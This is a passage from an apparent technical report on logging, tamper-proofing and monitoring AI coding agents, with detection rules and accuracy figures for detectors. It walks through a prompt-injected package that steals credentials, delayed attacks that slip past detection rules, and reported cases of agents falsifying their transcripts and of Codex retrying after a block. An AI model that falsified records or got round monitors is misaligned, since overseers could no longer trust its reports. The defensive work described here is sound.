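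Bao and colleagues' tool, AgentLoupe, addresses this by attaching a label to each request to the model. The label passes to processes the agent starts, to files those processes write, and to any process that later opens or runs one of those files. In a test of the scheduled attack, the labels linked the later connection to the original request. In a second test, they linked a command in one session to an earlier session that had written a hostile instruction into AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for agents.

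AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would miss both attacks, but they did not test it on either one. They also haven't measured how often their own labels are wrong. If many programs read a file that an agent has changed, the label can spread to activity that has little to do with the agent. Cui and colleagues' recorder puts similar labels on files but loses them when the machine restarts.

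### Parallel agents and shared accounts

Agents that run in separate harnesses have separate process trees. But when one harness runs several agents at once, all their commands descend from the same process. If two of them install packages within the same few seconds, process ancestry and timestamps can't reliably show which agent installed which package. Claude Code's traces include an identifier for each additional agent and for the agent that started it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers for individual agents, because a model's name or an agent's type can't distinguish identical copies.

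Shared accounts cause the same confusion in cloud logs. If an agent uses a developer's credentials, the logs show its actions under the developer's name. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for authenticated requests that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. An analyst can compare times and network addresses, but these won't distinguish a developer from an agent working on the same laptop at the same time.

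A better solution is to give each session its own credential. When Claude Code's web sessions run on a company's own infrastructure, Anthropic gives each one a signed token that internal services can use to confirm the session and identify the user who created it. As with other credentials, those services should log the identity but not the token.

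## Protecting the records and limiting what they expose

The left-date install script ran under the developer's account. A harness like Claude Code keeps its transcript in a file that belongs to the same account, so the script could have altered or deleted the best record of the session. It could also have copied the transcript, which might contain source code and passwords. A security team therefore has to keep attackers from changing or reading its records, and some measures that help with one make the other harder.

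### Keeping attackers from changing the log

Many agents write their log to an ordinary file on the machine where they work. Any program running under the user's account, including a malicious package or a local MCP server, can normally change that file. The harness may offer little protection. Pirch and colleagues tested four OpenClaw-type agents, and all four enforced their file access rules at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. An attacker who takes over that code may also be able to bypass the rules.

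The most useful remedy is to send each event to another machine immediately. In the left-date session, the harness started the npm command at 14:02:09.4 and the install script began running at 14:02:13.2. If the harness sends events immediately, the record of the command is on the other machine almost four seconds before the script starts. With batches sent every five seconds, that record could still be on the developer's machine when the script starts. Either way, later events are less trustworthy, because the script could interfere with the harness before it sends them. An attacker may also cut the machine off from the log server, so a machine that stops sending events while its agent is working needs checking.

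The harness needs a credential to send events, and malware may steal it. The credential should therefore be write-only, allowing its holder to add events but not read, change or delete them. A thief could still add false events, so the server should label every event it receives with the arrival time by its own clock and the identity of the sending machine.

Append-only storage accepts new records but prevents existing ones from being changed or deleted before a set date. In its strictest form, even an administrator cannot override this. The drawback is that a password logged by mistake cannot be removed until that date. OpenAI advises organisations to assume that models may attack the control environment, so the log server should also have different administrator passwords from the systems it records.

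### Hash chains

A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable. It uses a hash function H, like the one that produces the fingerprints in a lockfile. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. Each record's hash covers the record itself and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is record number i, h(i) is its hash, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Since each hash depends on the one before, the latest hash depends on every record in the log.

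Suppose a log has three records of the left-date session, and an attacker changes the second to show that the script opened a harmless README file. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Original text | Original hash | Correct hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent runs "npm install left-date" | 5a1c | 5a1c |
| 2 | Script opens the credentials file | e807 | 41f6 |
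| 3 | Script connects to 203.0.113.9 | 93bd | c25e |

If the attacker changes only the text, an investigator who recalculates the second hash gets 41f6, but the log still contains e807. If the attacker also replaces e807 with 41f6, the mismatch moves to the third record, whose hash should now be c25e instead of 93bd.

The attacker can replace that hash too. The calculation requires no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the file can rebuild the whole chain, and the altered log will pass every internal check. Someone therefore has to keep the latest hash where the attacker can't write to it. With 93bd stored on another system, the investigator sees that the log now ends in c25e and knows that someone changed it. The outside copy also lets the investigator detect the removal of the last record, which leaves a shorter but consistent chain.

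The outside copy protects only the records written before it was made. If a company stores the latest hash once a day, an attacker could tamper with up to a day's records unnoticed. Storing it every minute reduces that to a minute's records, takes little space, and narrows down when an altered record was written. The chain can't restore the original text, though, so the company still needs a second copy of the log.

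A chain also can't show that a record was true when the harness wrote it. If malware makes the harness log a false command, the chain will preserve it. The chain can't show that the log is complete, either. The harness didn't detect the left-date script opening the credentials file, so a chain over the harness's log alone would be intact but lack the most important event. The only remedy for either problem is to compare the log with an independent one, such as the kernel's or the network gateway's.

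### Falsified transcripts in the July 2026 incident

Agents have already falsified records of their own work. After the intrusion at Hugging Face, two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what its agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents extensively researched how to fake, edit or delete parts of their transcripts. Roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained falsified passages, in which the recorded tool calls did not match what the agent had done. All the falsification they saw was small in scale.

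The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July, and analysed only agents that had used an unauthorised message board during a cybersecurity test, so the 7% is not a rate for agents in general. Many of those agents had tasks that were impossible to complete. They believed, apparently wrongly, that an automated grader would check their transcripts to see whether they had solved the task as intended, which gave them a reason to falsify the evidence. The figure is also uncertain because the transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

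In its own report that month, OpenAI agreed that models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs. But it said none of the observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use had affected the logs that reach its graders and monitors. It also found little evidence that the models had tried to deceive human reviewers.

Both statements could be true. Wijk and colleagues describe the transcripts they read, while OpenAI describes the logs its graders and monitors use. A system can record the same tool call at more than one point, so the two sets of records may differ. OpenAI's assurance also covers only the attempts the company observed, and the most successful falsifications would be the hardest to observe. Neither report can establish whether the other is right, because the METR team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no remit to check its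 claims. It would help if OpenAI published a comparison of the two sets of records for the affected sessions.

A hash chain would have solved only part of this problem. Some agents wanted to remove evidence already in their transcripts, and a chain with an outside copy of its latest hash would have exposed such a change, but not a tool call that was false from the start. The models' reasoning may be more useful for catching false calls, since OpenAI says the models wrote very openly about their attempts to deceive. This supports logging reasoning, but depending on it would be risky because a model could falsify a record without writing about it.

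### What attackers can get from agent traces

A full trace contains whatever the agent read. Pirch and colleagues note that this can include sensitive data the user was never meant to see.

In October 2026, attackers reached such traces at Warp, whose development environment lets programmers direct AI agents. Warp's chief executive, Zach Lloyd, said the company believed the incident was "an active and narrow-banded exploitation of a vendor in Warp's infrastructure". He said Warp detected the operation within hours, and estimated that roughly 1% of users may have been affected, according to Bot Mutiny's *Warp Vendor Attack Exposed AI Agent Logs and Telemetry* (2026). Antipov (2026), in *Взлом подрядчика — и журналы ИИ-агентов Warp под угрозой*, calculates that this would be about 8,000 people, based on Warp's figure of at least 800,000 users.

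The harm is hard to judge because, when the breach became public, Warp did not name the vendor or say whether the traces contained source code, prompts or credentials. Users may also have had more data at risk than they expected. Antipov points out that Warp's users can turn off analytics collection, but that conversations and agent runs in the cloud need their own records to work. Turning off analytics does not delete those records.

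In *An update on our recent security incident*, Cursor, which makes a coding agent, traces a breach of its systems to an access key it had issued to Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. David's *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026) reports that the key gave access to a store of coding-agent traces, some of which still contained credentials. Less than 0.01% of customers had credentials in the traces. The attacker used the credentials to get further into Cursor's systems and eventually launched a supply-chain attack by putting a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into the marketplace from which Cursor's users install extensions.

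Prompts can also leak from companies that have promised not to keep them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole prompts from three companies that host models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to such hosts, responded by removing 125 endpoints from the set it offers customers who want no data retained. Storing no prompts reduces what an intruder can steal from a host, but the intruder may still be able to copy prompts as they arrive.

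### Reducing the exposure, and what it costs an investigator

#### Redaction before export

Sensitive text should be redacted, or removed, from a record before the record leaves the machine. Otherwise, every system that handles the record on the way also receives the secret. Warp's *Secret Redaction* describes a feature that searches for patterns typical of passwords, keys and personal data, and removes the matches before anything goes to Warp or a model provider. The feature is off by default, but a company's administrators can set redaction for everyone.

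Redaction patterns work well for keys with a fixed format, such as those that always begin with the same letters, but they can easily miss an ordinary password in the middle of a sentence. They can also remove harmless text that an investigator needs, such as a package hash, which looks much like a key.

Even accurate redaction can hide which credential an attacker took. If the log replaces every key with the word "removed", an analyst can't tell whether three sessions exposed the same key or three different ones. A better log replaces each credential with a short code that is always the same for that credential, such as "credential 4f2a". The company can calculate the codes with a secret kept outside the log, so that someone who steals the log can't test guesses against them. The analyst can then find every session that handled the stolen credential and cancel that credential.

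#### Separate storage of content

If a company stores content separately from the main log, as OpenTelemetry recommends for sensitive data, an analyst can still follow most of the left-date session from times, commands and addresses. The analyst needs the content only to find out where the package's name came from. But to search the content itself, for example to find every session that read a certain malicious README, someone needs access to the whole content store.

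Separate storage also lets a company delete a prompt and still verify the hash chain. If the chain covers a prompt's full text, nobody can verify that record after the prompt is deleted. The record can instead contain just a hash of the prompt. Until the company deletes the prompt, an investigator can use the hash to check that nobody has changed the text. If the text is short, such as a phone number, someone could recover it from the hash by hashing every possible number until one matched. The usual solution is to add a long random value to the text before hashing it, and to delete that value along with the text.

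#### Access control

Only a few people should be able to read the content, and the system should log each time they do. The Cursor breach showed that these limits have to cover suppliers as well as employees. David recommends restricting what each supplier's key can open and which networks it works from, and sending suppliers as little data as possible. Encrypting data at rest, as Warp does for all user data according to its *Security overview*, protects against the theft of a disk. But access limits are still needed, because a system normally decrypts data for anyone who presents a valid key, including a stolen one.

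Strict access control can slow an investigation. An analyst who finds a suspicious session overnight may have to wait hours for permission to read it. Companies can allow emergency access and review each use afterwards.

#### Retention

Deleting old records limits what a thief can take. Most of the traces the attacker copied from Cursor's store dated from 2025, so a retention period of a few months would have removed many of them.

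Investigators often start late, however. The PromptMink campaign went on for seven months, and outside researchers took four months to link the RubyGems uploads to OpenAI's agents. Claude Code's default of 30 days for local transcripts would have been far too short in either case. A company could compromise by keeping small, less sensitive records, such as times, package versions and network addresses, for a year or more, and the content for perhaps three months. It also needs a way to pause deletion as soon as it suspects an incident.

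### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. It includes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Three articles deal with logs:

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates.
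- Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, including hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. Separate rules cover the reporting of serious incidents.

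An ordinary coding agent usually falls outside the high-risk category, so the Act would not have required a log of the left-date session. If a company used a similar agent to rank job applicants, the duties would apply, and 30 days of transcripts would not be enough if those were its only logs. But Article 12 does not specify that a log must include tool calls or the text a model read, and it does not require hash chains, so a company could comply with it and still be unable to investigate a prompt injection.

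The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement on AI safety, includes a principle of auditability, which isn't legally binding. In general, a system is auditable if someone other than its operator can check what it did. An outside auditor therefore has to be able to trust the logs as well as obtain them, and a retention period doesn't make them trustworthy.

### How much to log

The main argument for fuller logs is that investigators often can't recover what a harness did not record. In the METR investigation, for example, the team had the agents' raw reasoning as well as their actions. Without the reasoning, the team would have found it much harder to explain why the agents joined the attack.

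The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. Security is a legitimate purpose, but the chance that data might be useful one day is a weak reason to keep every prompt from every employee. Logs may also contain data about people who have never used the agent, such as customers whose records it read while fixing a database.

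Employees also object that a log identifying the developer in every event records when that person works, what they don't know and how often they need help. A manager could use it to compare staff, even if the company introduced it to catch malware. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a legal say over technical systems that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance.

The objections to logging content are much stronger than those to logging what the machine did. An analyst can learn that an install script opened a credentials file without reading the developer's conversation with the agent. That is another reason to log full content only for agents that handle untrusted material. The company should also rule out using the logs to assess performance, and let employees' representatives check who has opened them. These measures are partly for security, because developers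 who think their employer is reading their prompts may switch to a personal account on an agent that the company doesn't log.

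## Turning records into alerts

An analyst who knew which tool call to examine could join the left-date trace to the operating system's records. On most days nobody knows where to look, so a company needs software that searches the records as they arrive and raises alerts for someone to investigate. This software usually runs in the SIEM or the endpoint security product.

### Four kinds of detection

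| Method | Input | Logic | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule on one event | A single event, such as a process opening a file | Compares the event with a written condition | An alert that names the rule and the process | Harmless work meets the condition |
| Rule on a sequence | Several linked events | Looks for a combination within a set time | An alert that lists the linked events | The attacker changes the timing or splits the steps between processes |
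| Departure from normal behaviour | Current activity and the past activity of that agent or user | Measures how unusual the activity is | A score, with an alert above some threshold | New but harmless work looks unusual |
| Language model as judge | The user's request and the agent's actions, sometimes with tool results | Asks a model whether the actions fit the request | A verdict, often with an explanation | The model misjudges the actions, or hostile text misleads it |

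Fixed rules take little computing power to run, and an analyst can see exactly why one fired. An AgentSpy alert, for example, gives the rule, the process, its command line and its working folder. But rules become outdated. One Sophos rule, more than five years old, looks for an odd way of formatting PowerShell commands that attackers once used to disguise them. Coding agents now write PowerShell in a similar style, so Sophos has had to tighten the rule.

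Comparing an agent's actions with its past behaviour works best when the agent has a narrow job. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes this method for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. A monitor learns what each agent normally requests, then alerts on a new kind of request or an abnormal rate. A coding agent's commands change with every task, so the same method would probably raise many more false alarms on a developer's laptop.

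Meta's AlignmentCheck uses a language model as a judge. For each action, the model receives the original request and a list of the agent's previous actions, and judges whether the new step serves a purpose the user never asked for. The list leaves out tool results, so a prompt injection in a web page or test file does not reach the judge directly. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, repeated about 500 of its judgements with each of two models and got the same answer 97% of the time. In the left-date session, AlignmentCheck would receive a request to fix a test and a command that installs a date package. The command fits the request well, so AlignmentCheck would probably not flag it.

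### A sequence rule for the left-date session

The operating system's records contain better evidence. This rule looks for a package installation that leads to a credential read and an outside connection:

```
when process P starts a package install:
    for the next 60 seconds, watch every descendant D of P
        if D opens a file on the credential list
        and D connects to an address not on the approved list:
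            raise an alert with the session, P's command, D, the file and the address
```

In the left-date session, npm started at 14:02:09.5. Its descendant, process 4232, opened the credentials file 4.1 seconds later and connected to 203.0.113.9 after another 0.3 seconds, so the rule would fire at 14:02:13.9. The rule accepts the two steps in either order, because a script could open the connection before reading the file. It only works with a recorder that logs file reads.

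Suppose a developer installs a harmless image package whose install script downloads a prebuilt binary from the maker's server, which isn't on the approved list. A simpler rule that checked only for an installation followed by an unapproved connection would raise an alert. The rule above would not, because the script doesn't open a credentials file.

The rule can still raise a false alert on a slightly different package. npm keeps its settings in a file called .npmrc, which may also hold a login token, so a cautious team would put it on the credential list. If the image package's script starts npm again to fetch an extra component from the maker's server, the second npm opens .npmrc and then makes an unapproved connection, which triggers the alert. The team could exempt npm's own reads of .npmrc, but should not exempt everything npm starts, since that would include the left-date script.

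A delayed attack gets past the rule more easily. If the left-date script waited two minutes before reading the file, the 60-second window would already have closed. A longer window would catch it but would require tracking more processes. No window would help if the script scheduled a job for that evening, because the job would not descend from npm. The same is true if the hostile code is in the body of the package and runs when the agent starts the test. The backdoors that AgentSpy missed were also delayed.

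Elastic, which sells a SIEM and endpoint security software, argues that rules matching a sequence of actions are easier to evade than rules matching a single outcome, such as a process reading credentials or contacting an unusual address. That seems right for the delayed attack. A rule that fires whenever an unfamiliar program opens the cloud credentials file would catch it regardless of timing, but would also fire on every new tool that a developer legitimately logs in with. A team could reasonably run both kinds of rule and treat a sequence match as more urgent.

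### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a fake key or password that no legitimate program has any reason to use. For example, the company creates a cloud key with no permissions, puts it where a thief would look, and sets an alert for any attempt to use it. If the left-date script had copied such a key along with the real ones, the attacker's first attempt to use it would have triggered the alert, even from a computer the company had never seen.

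A decoy key can expose a theft however the thief got the key. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI agents, recommends decoys because the thief could be an agent's tool, an editor extension or a program unconnected with the agent. However, the alert comes only after the theft, and only if the attacker tries the decoy. An attacker may also recognise a poor decoy. *PHANTOM* (2026) describes a typical one as a cloud key with the default region and a generic user name, whereas a real key would reflect the organisation's names and habits.

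Agents make it harder to choose where to hide a decoy credential. Arize suggests putting it in an ordinary credentials file, where malware will find it. But a legitimate agent trying to fix a failed login may read the same file and try every key in it. Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, consider decoy credentials safe from false alarms only in places that a legitimate agent has no reason to read. For a developer's laptop, Arize's choice is probably still better, because the company would want to know about any agent that tries unfamiliar keys.

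Rassul and Rashid also gave agents decoy tools, with names that no legitimate task would call for, and a list of approved values for the arguments of real tools, such as known bank accounts. They tested these traps in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted prompt injections. The traps detected 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. They raised no false alarms in 485 harmless runs, all on GPT-4o-mini.

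The list of approved values triggered many of the alerts. On GPT-4o-mini it fired 120 times, compared with 15 for the decoy tools. A real company would have to update the list more often, because its staff pay new suppliers and write to new addresses. The decoy credentials never fired in the standard tests, because the agents used tools that did not open the files containing them. They fired in separate attacks that tried to steal credentials, but these results are weak evidence of how often a decoy on a developer's machine would detect credential theft.

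### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if attacks are rare enough. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Here π is the share of cases that are malicious, d is the detection rate (the share of malicious cases that raise an alert), and f is the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that raise one).

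Suppose a company's agents take 200,000 actions a day in 1,000 sessions, and one action in one session is malicious. The company could judge every action separately or judge each session as a whole. With invented but plausible rates, the results would be:

| | Judging actions | Judging sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a day | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| Malicious cases | 1 | 1 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 80% |
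| False-alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Expected correct alerts a day | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Expected false alerts a day | About 200 | About 5 |
| Precision | About 0.45% | About 14% |

The action detector is better on both rates, but an analyst would have to review more than 200 of its alerts to find one attack, compared with about seven from the session detector.

The improvement comes from judging 200 times fewer cases while the false-alarm rate rises only fivefold. Keeping the increase that small is difficult. If the company flagged every session that contained at least one flagged action, and false alarms were spread at random, a harmless session of 200 actions would have an 18% chance of being flagged (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). That would produce about 180 false alerts a day, almost no gain. To reach 0.5%, the detector has to use the rest of the session to dismiss most of these alarms, for instance when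 the developer had asked for the command that looked suspicious.

False alarms tend to cluster because one harmless job can set off the same rule dozens of times. Grouping alerts by session therefore reduces the number to review, even without a better detector. But each session takes longer to check than a single action, and a verdict on a whole session comes too late to prevent a theft during that session.

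The result also depends on how often attacks happen, which no company knows in advance. With one malicious session a month instead of one a day, the session detector would still raise about 150 false alerts a month, so its precision would fall to about 0.5%.

### Alerts in real workplaces

The best available counts come from security vendors, which have something to sell and mostly see their own customers. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reviewed about 16.9 million alerts at customers of Intezer, whose software investigates alerts automatically. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, came from the use of AI tools, and their number rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Fishbein sorted them by what had actually happened:

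- 94.1% were noise, legitimate activity that set off a detection written before agents existed.
- 5.8% were security risks without an attack, such as an agent running with its permission prompts turned off.
- 0.02% were real attacks.

A rise of 685% means nearly eight times as many alerts. The same article later says alerts grew 18-fold in six months, without explaining the difference. It doesn't give the number of customers or agents, but it mentions expanding to new customers during the period, so wider coverage may explain part of the growth. It also doesn't say how Intezer checked its classification. The large share of noise is more believable than the exact figures, partly because Sophos independently found the same problem.

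The 0.02% comes to about 15 alerts. The attacks were mainly phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait, and Fishbein reports that none came through an organisation's own agent. This is some evidence that attacks through agents were rare at these companies, but the data would not include any attack that raised no alert.

Severity labels were a poor guide to which alerts mattered. One detection at one customer produced 55% of the alerts labeled "critical", and the cause was a developer's coding agent setting up a shell. Intezer's software closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts automatically and sent 5.4% to a human analyst. That keeps the workload manageable, but the company then depends on the software not to close an alert about a real incident.

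Over seven days in June, Sophos recorded which of its blocking rules coding agents triggered on customers' Windows machines, counting each machine once per rule category. Rules against credential theft made up 56.2% of the total, and rules against suspicious ways of running programs made up 28.8%. These figures show which categories agents trigger on the most machines, but they can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate because Sophos doesn't give the number of machines or the number of harmless actions.

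Elastic advises against ignoring everything a trusted agent starts. In the left-date session, the install script was a descendant of the coding agent, so such an exemption would have covered the theft. A narrower exemption might allow one signed program to run one command in one kind of folder. Sophos similarly recommends adjusting some rules for known agents while leaving others unchanged, because decrypting a browser's saved passwords is risky no matter what does it. Alerts about disabled permission prompts could go to whoever manages the agents' settings, since they require a configuration change rather than an investigation.

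#### Elastic's monitoring of Claude Code

Elastic's security team also monitors how the company's staff use Claude Code and Claude Cowork, a related desktop agent. In *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic*, Niemi describes how the team turned on recording of prompts and tool details and sends the events to its SIEM. The team wants to detect unusual shell commands, unexpected MCP servers, people who automatically approve risky tools, and sessions that cost far more than normal. When one of these looks suspicious, an analyst can match it to the endpoint records by machine and time.

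The SIEM stored numbers such as cost as text by default and could not add them up, so the team had to change the field types before it could create an alert on expensive sessions. Shell commands arrive inside a larger block of data, and the team had not yet given them their own field, which would make detection rules easier to write. Niemi's account is useful evidence that a company can collect these records from many developers. It doesn't establish how well the alerts work, because the team is still building them and Niemi gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

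#### Arize's credential-theft monitor

Arize built a monitor after the release of a malicious version of Nx's editor extension, which Arize says ran on roughly 6,000 machines in May 2026. After each session, the monitor counts the files the agent read outside its project folder, and it sends an alert if the total for the past 24 hours is above zero.

In Arize's demonstration, ten normal sessions read only project files, and one simulated attack read seven files elsewhere, including cloud credentials and a login key. The monitor caught the attack, but this was almost certain because Arize invented both kinds of session and no agent read any real files. Real agents often read installed libraries and caches outside the project, and with a threshold of zero, a single such read would trigger the alert. Arize recommends a list of trusted folders to address this, but does not measure how many false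 alarms would remain.

The monitor would also have missed the attack that inspired it. As Arize acknowledges, the Nx extension read the files with its own code, so the reads appeared in the machine's records but not in any agent's trace. The monitor would have missed the left-date script for the same reason.

### How accurate detectors are on recorded sessions

Researchers usually test detectors on collections of recorded sessions, some harmless and some containing an attack. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven such evaluations. In the test sets that contained both kinds of session, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total. No company has rates close to that, and the share of attacks strongly affects how many alerts are correct. Abbasi and colleagues also tested detectors themselves, including a statistical model that uses tool names and simple features such as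 session length. It caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of harmless sessions. If half of all sessions were attacks, 80% of its alerts would be correct, but if 2% were attacks, only 7.6% would be.

The table compares several detectors on two datasets. AgentDrift consists of synthetic sessions that a language model wrote. The AgentDojo data are recordings of real models working on its simulated tasks, with 2,294 successful attacks and only 392 harmless sessions. The last column uses the precision formula to calculate each detector's precision when one session in 1,000 is malicious, as in the invented company.

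| Detector | Sessions | Attacks detected | False-alarm rate | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model of tools and behaviour | AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.4% |
| Neural network that reads the order of tool calls | AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.3% |
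| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 0.5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 2.3% |

All of these have false-alarm rates far above the 0.5% in the invented example. At 1,000 sessions a day, even the best would raise about 38 false alerts. The rate also depends on the mix of harmless sessions. The statistical model flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of those chosen because they resemble attacks. Developers who manage servers and credentials all day may produce many sessions that resemble attacks.

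Some published results look much better. *DriftNet* (2026) reports 12 missed attacks and 14 false alarms in 1,722 AgentDrift sessions, 45% of which were attacks. That is a detection rate of about 98% and a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. In eight of the 12 missed attacks, the agent didn't carry out the hostile instruction until later in the session, and the 60-second rule is also weak against delayed attacks like these.

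Such scores may not carry over to a company. Abbasi and colleagues built their own version of DriftNet's design and measured its AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless session. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their version scored 0.998 on AgentDrift but 0.481 on AgentDojo. None of the detectors they trained on AgentDrift did better than guessing on AgentDojo.

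This is probably because the detectors had learned patterns in how the researchers made the data. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training sessions and in fewer than 5% of the attacks, so a detector could do well by looking for the year. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in nearly every attack and in no harmless session. AlignmentCheck, which had not been trained on either collection, kept its accuracy on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of about 0.93. However, Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, which may have inflated the result.

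Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, found a similar problem within a single collection, RAS-Eval, which has 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacks. A detector that used only tool names, response lengths and a code for the arguments had an AUROC of 0.90 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, but 0.64 on new tasks. Adding the content of the arguments and results raised the AUROC on new tasks to 0.89, and the best method reached 0.975. This is another reason to record content, although the attacked sessions all came from one model and the harmless ones from eight, so the detectors may partly have learned to recognise the model.

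Detectors can also become less accurate when a company adds new tools. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding the names of some tools from their detectors. When about half the tools were unfamiliar, the more complex detectors no longer outperformed one that ignored tool names. When all of them were unfamiliar, the neural network's false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Training it with some tool names randomly hidden kept the rate below about 7%. A company should therefore expect to recheck its detector after connecting its agents to a new MCP server, and a vendor's accuracy figure can't replace a few weeks of testing on the company's own sessions.

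### When an alert should block an action

A false alert takes some of an analyst's time, but if it also blocks an action, it interrupts somebody's work, and people tend to turn off tools that do this often. Rassul and Rashid cite the TaskShield defence, which let only about 2% of attacks through but also blocked about 30% of legitimate requests. In the invented company, blocking on the action detector's alerts would stop about 200 harmless actions a day.

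Blocking also has to happen before the harm. The sequence rule fires when the left-date script opens its connection, and the script can then send a small file in a fraction of a second. If the alert goes to a SIEM first, the credentials will be stolen before anyone reads it. It is better to block the script 0.3 seconds earlier, when it opens the file, and some eBPF tools can do this. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives the example of Tetragon, which can kill a process that tries to open a credential path in a sandbox that should contain no credentials.

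That rule is safe in a sandbox because no harmless program should meet its condition. On a laptop, harmless programs do read credentials, so the condition has to be narrower. Elastic's detection rules include one for AI tools that read sensitive files, and its prevention rules include one for processes in suspicious folders that read cloud credentials. For left-date, a company could block anything an install script starts from reading credentials, and only send a notification when the agent itself reads them. A few packages might fail to install, but a developer can approve an exception and try again.

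An unfamiliar network address is harder to judge, because the harmless image package also needs to connect to one. The network gateway can hold the connection and ask a person. If nobody is available, as with a scheduled job at night, refusing is usually safer. The job can run again in the morning, whereas allowing the connection could leak credentials that can't be taken back.

A detector that judges whole sessions can only send an alert, because the session is over by the time it reaches a verdict. A language model can judge each action before it happens, but this adds delay and cost to every step. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reduces both by running simpler checks first and sending the model only the actions those checks can't decide. It measures success by the share of harmless sessions it lets through and the share of attacks it stops at or before the injected action. These are the right figures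 to ask for before letting any detector block actions.

An agent may keep trying after it is blocked. In one case that Sophos recorded, Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official website with a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. Sophos blocked it, so Codex tried several variations and then a second tool, which Sophos also blocked. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a spike in refused calls as a strong signal of a prompt injection, but Codex produced such a spike while doing something harmless. A block should therefore also trigger a notification that includes the agent's later attempts, so that an analyst can find out what the agent was trying to do and whether any of those attempts succeeded.

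## Reconstructing what happened after an incident

An alert usually identifies only one or two events. In the left-date session, the sequence rule would give an analyst a process, a credentials file and an outside address. The analyst would still have to answer four questions:

| Question | Records that help to answer it |
|---|---|
| What was the entry point? | Process records, package and tool versions, and the text the model had read |
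| What did the agent do because of it? | Tool calls with their arguments and results, and the processes they started |
| What did the attack reach? | File reads, network connections, and the logs of cloud accounts and other services |
| Does the same thing appear elsewhere? | Package proxy and gateway logs for all machines, and stored transcripts of other sessions |

Answering the questions in this order helps because each answer narrows the next search. Once the analyst knows the entry point, for example, anything the agent did earlier in the session is less likely to be part of the attack.

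An alert often comes partway through an incident. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) describes a provenance graph, which links processes, files, network connections and users by cause and effect. An analyst can follow the links backward from an alert to the root cause, or forward to the damage. The process tree of the left-date session is a small example of such a graph.

### The information an investigator needs

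Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and harness. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the material the agent read. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes, such as overlooking a warning or misunderstanding a request. To test explanations of all three kinds, an investigator needs:

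- **Activity logs**, which contain the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, such as a filter that looks for prompt injections.
- **System documentation and access**, which include the exact version, its settings and a list of recent changes. After a severe incident, investigators may also need access to the model itself.
- **Information about tools**, which covers each tool's version, what it allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access to it, and its state before and after the agent used it.

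Separate logs for each component help locate a failure. If a hostile email reached the model, the filter's log could show whether the filter examined the email and passed it, or never received it.

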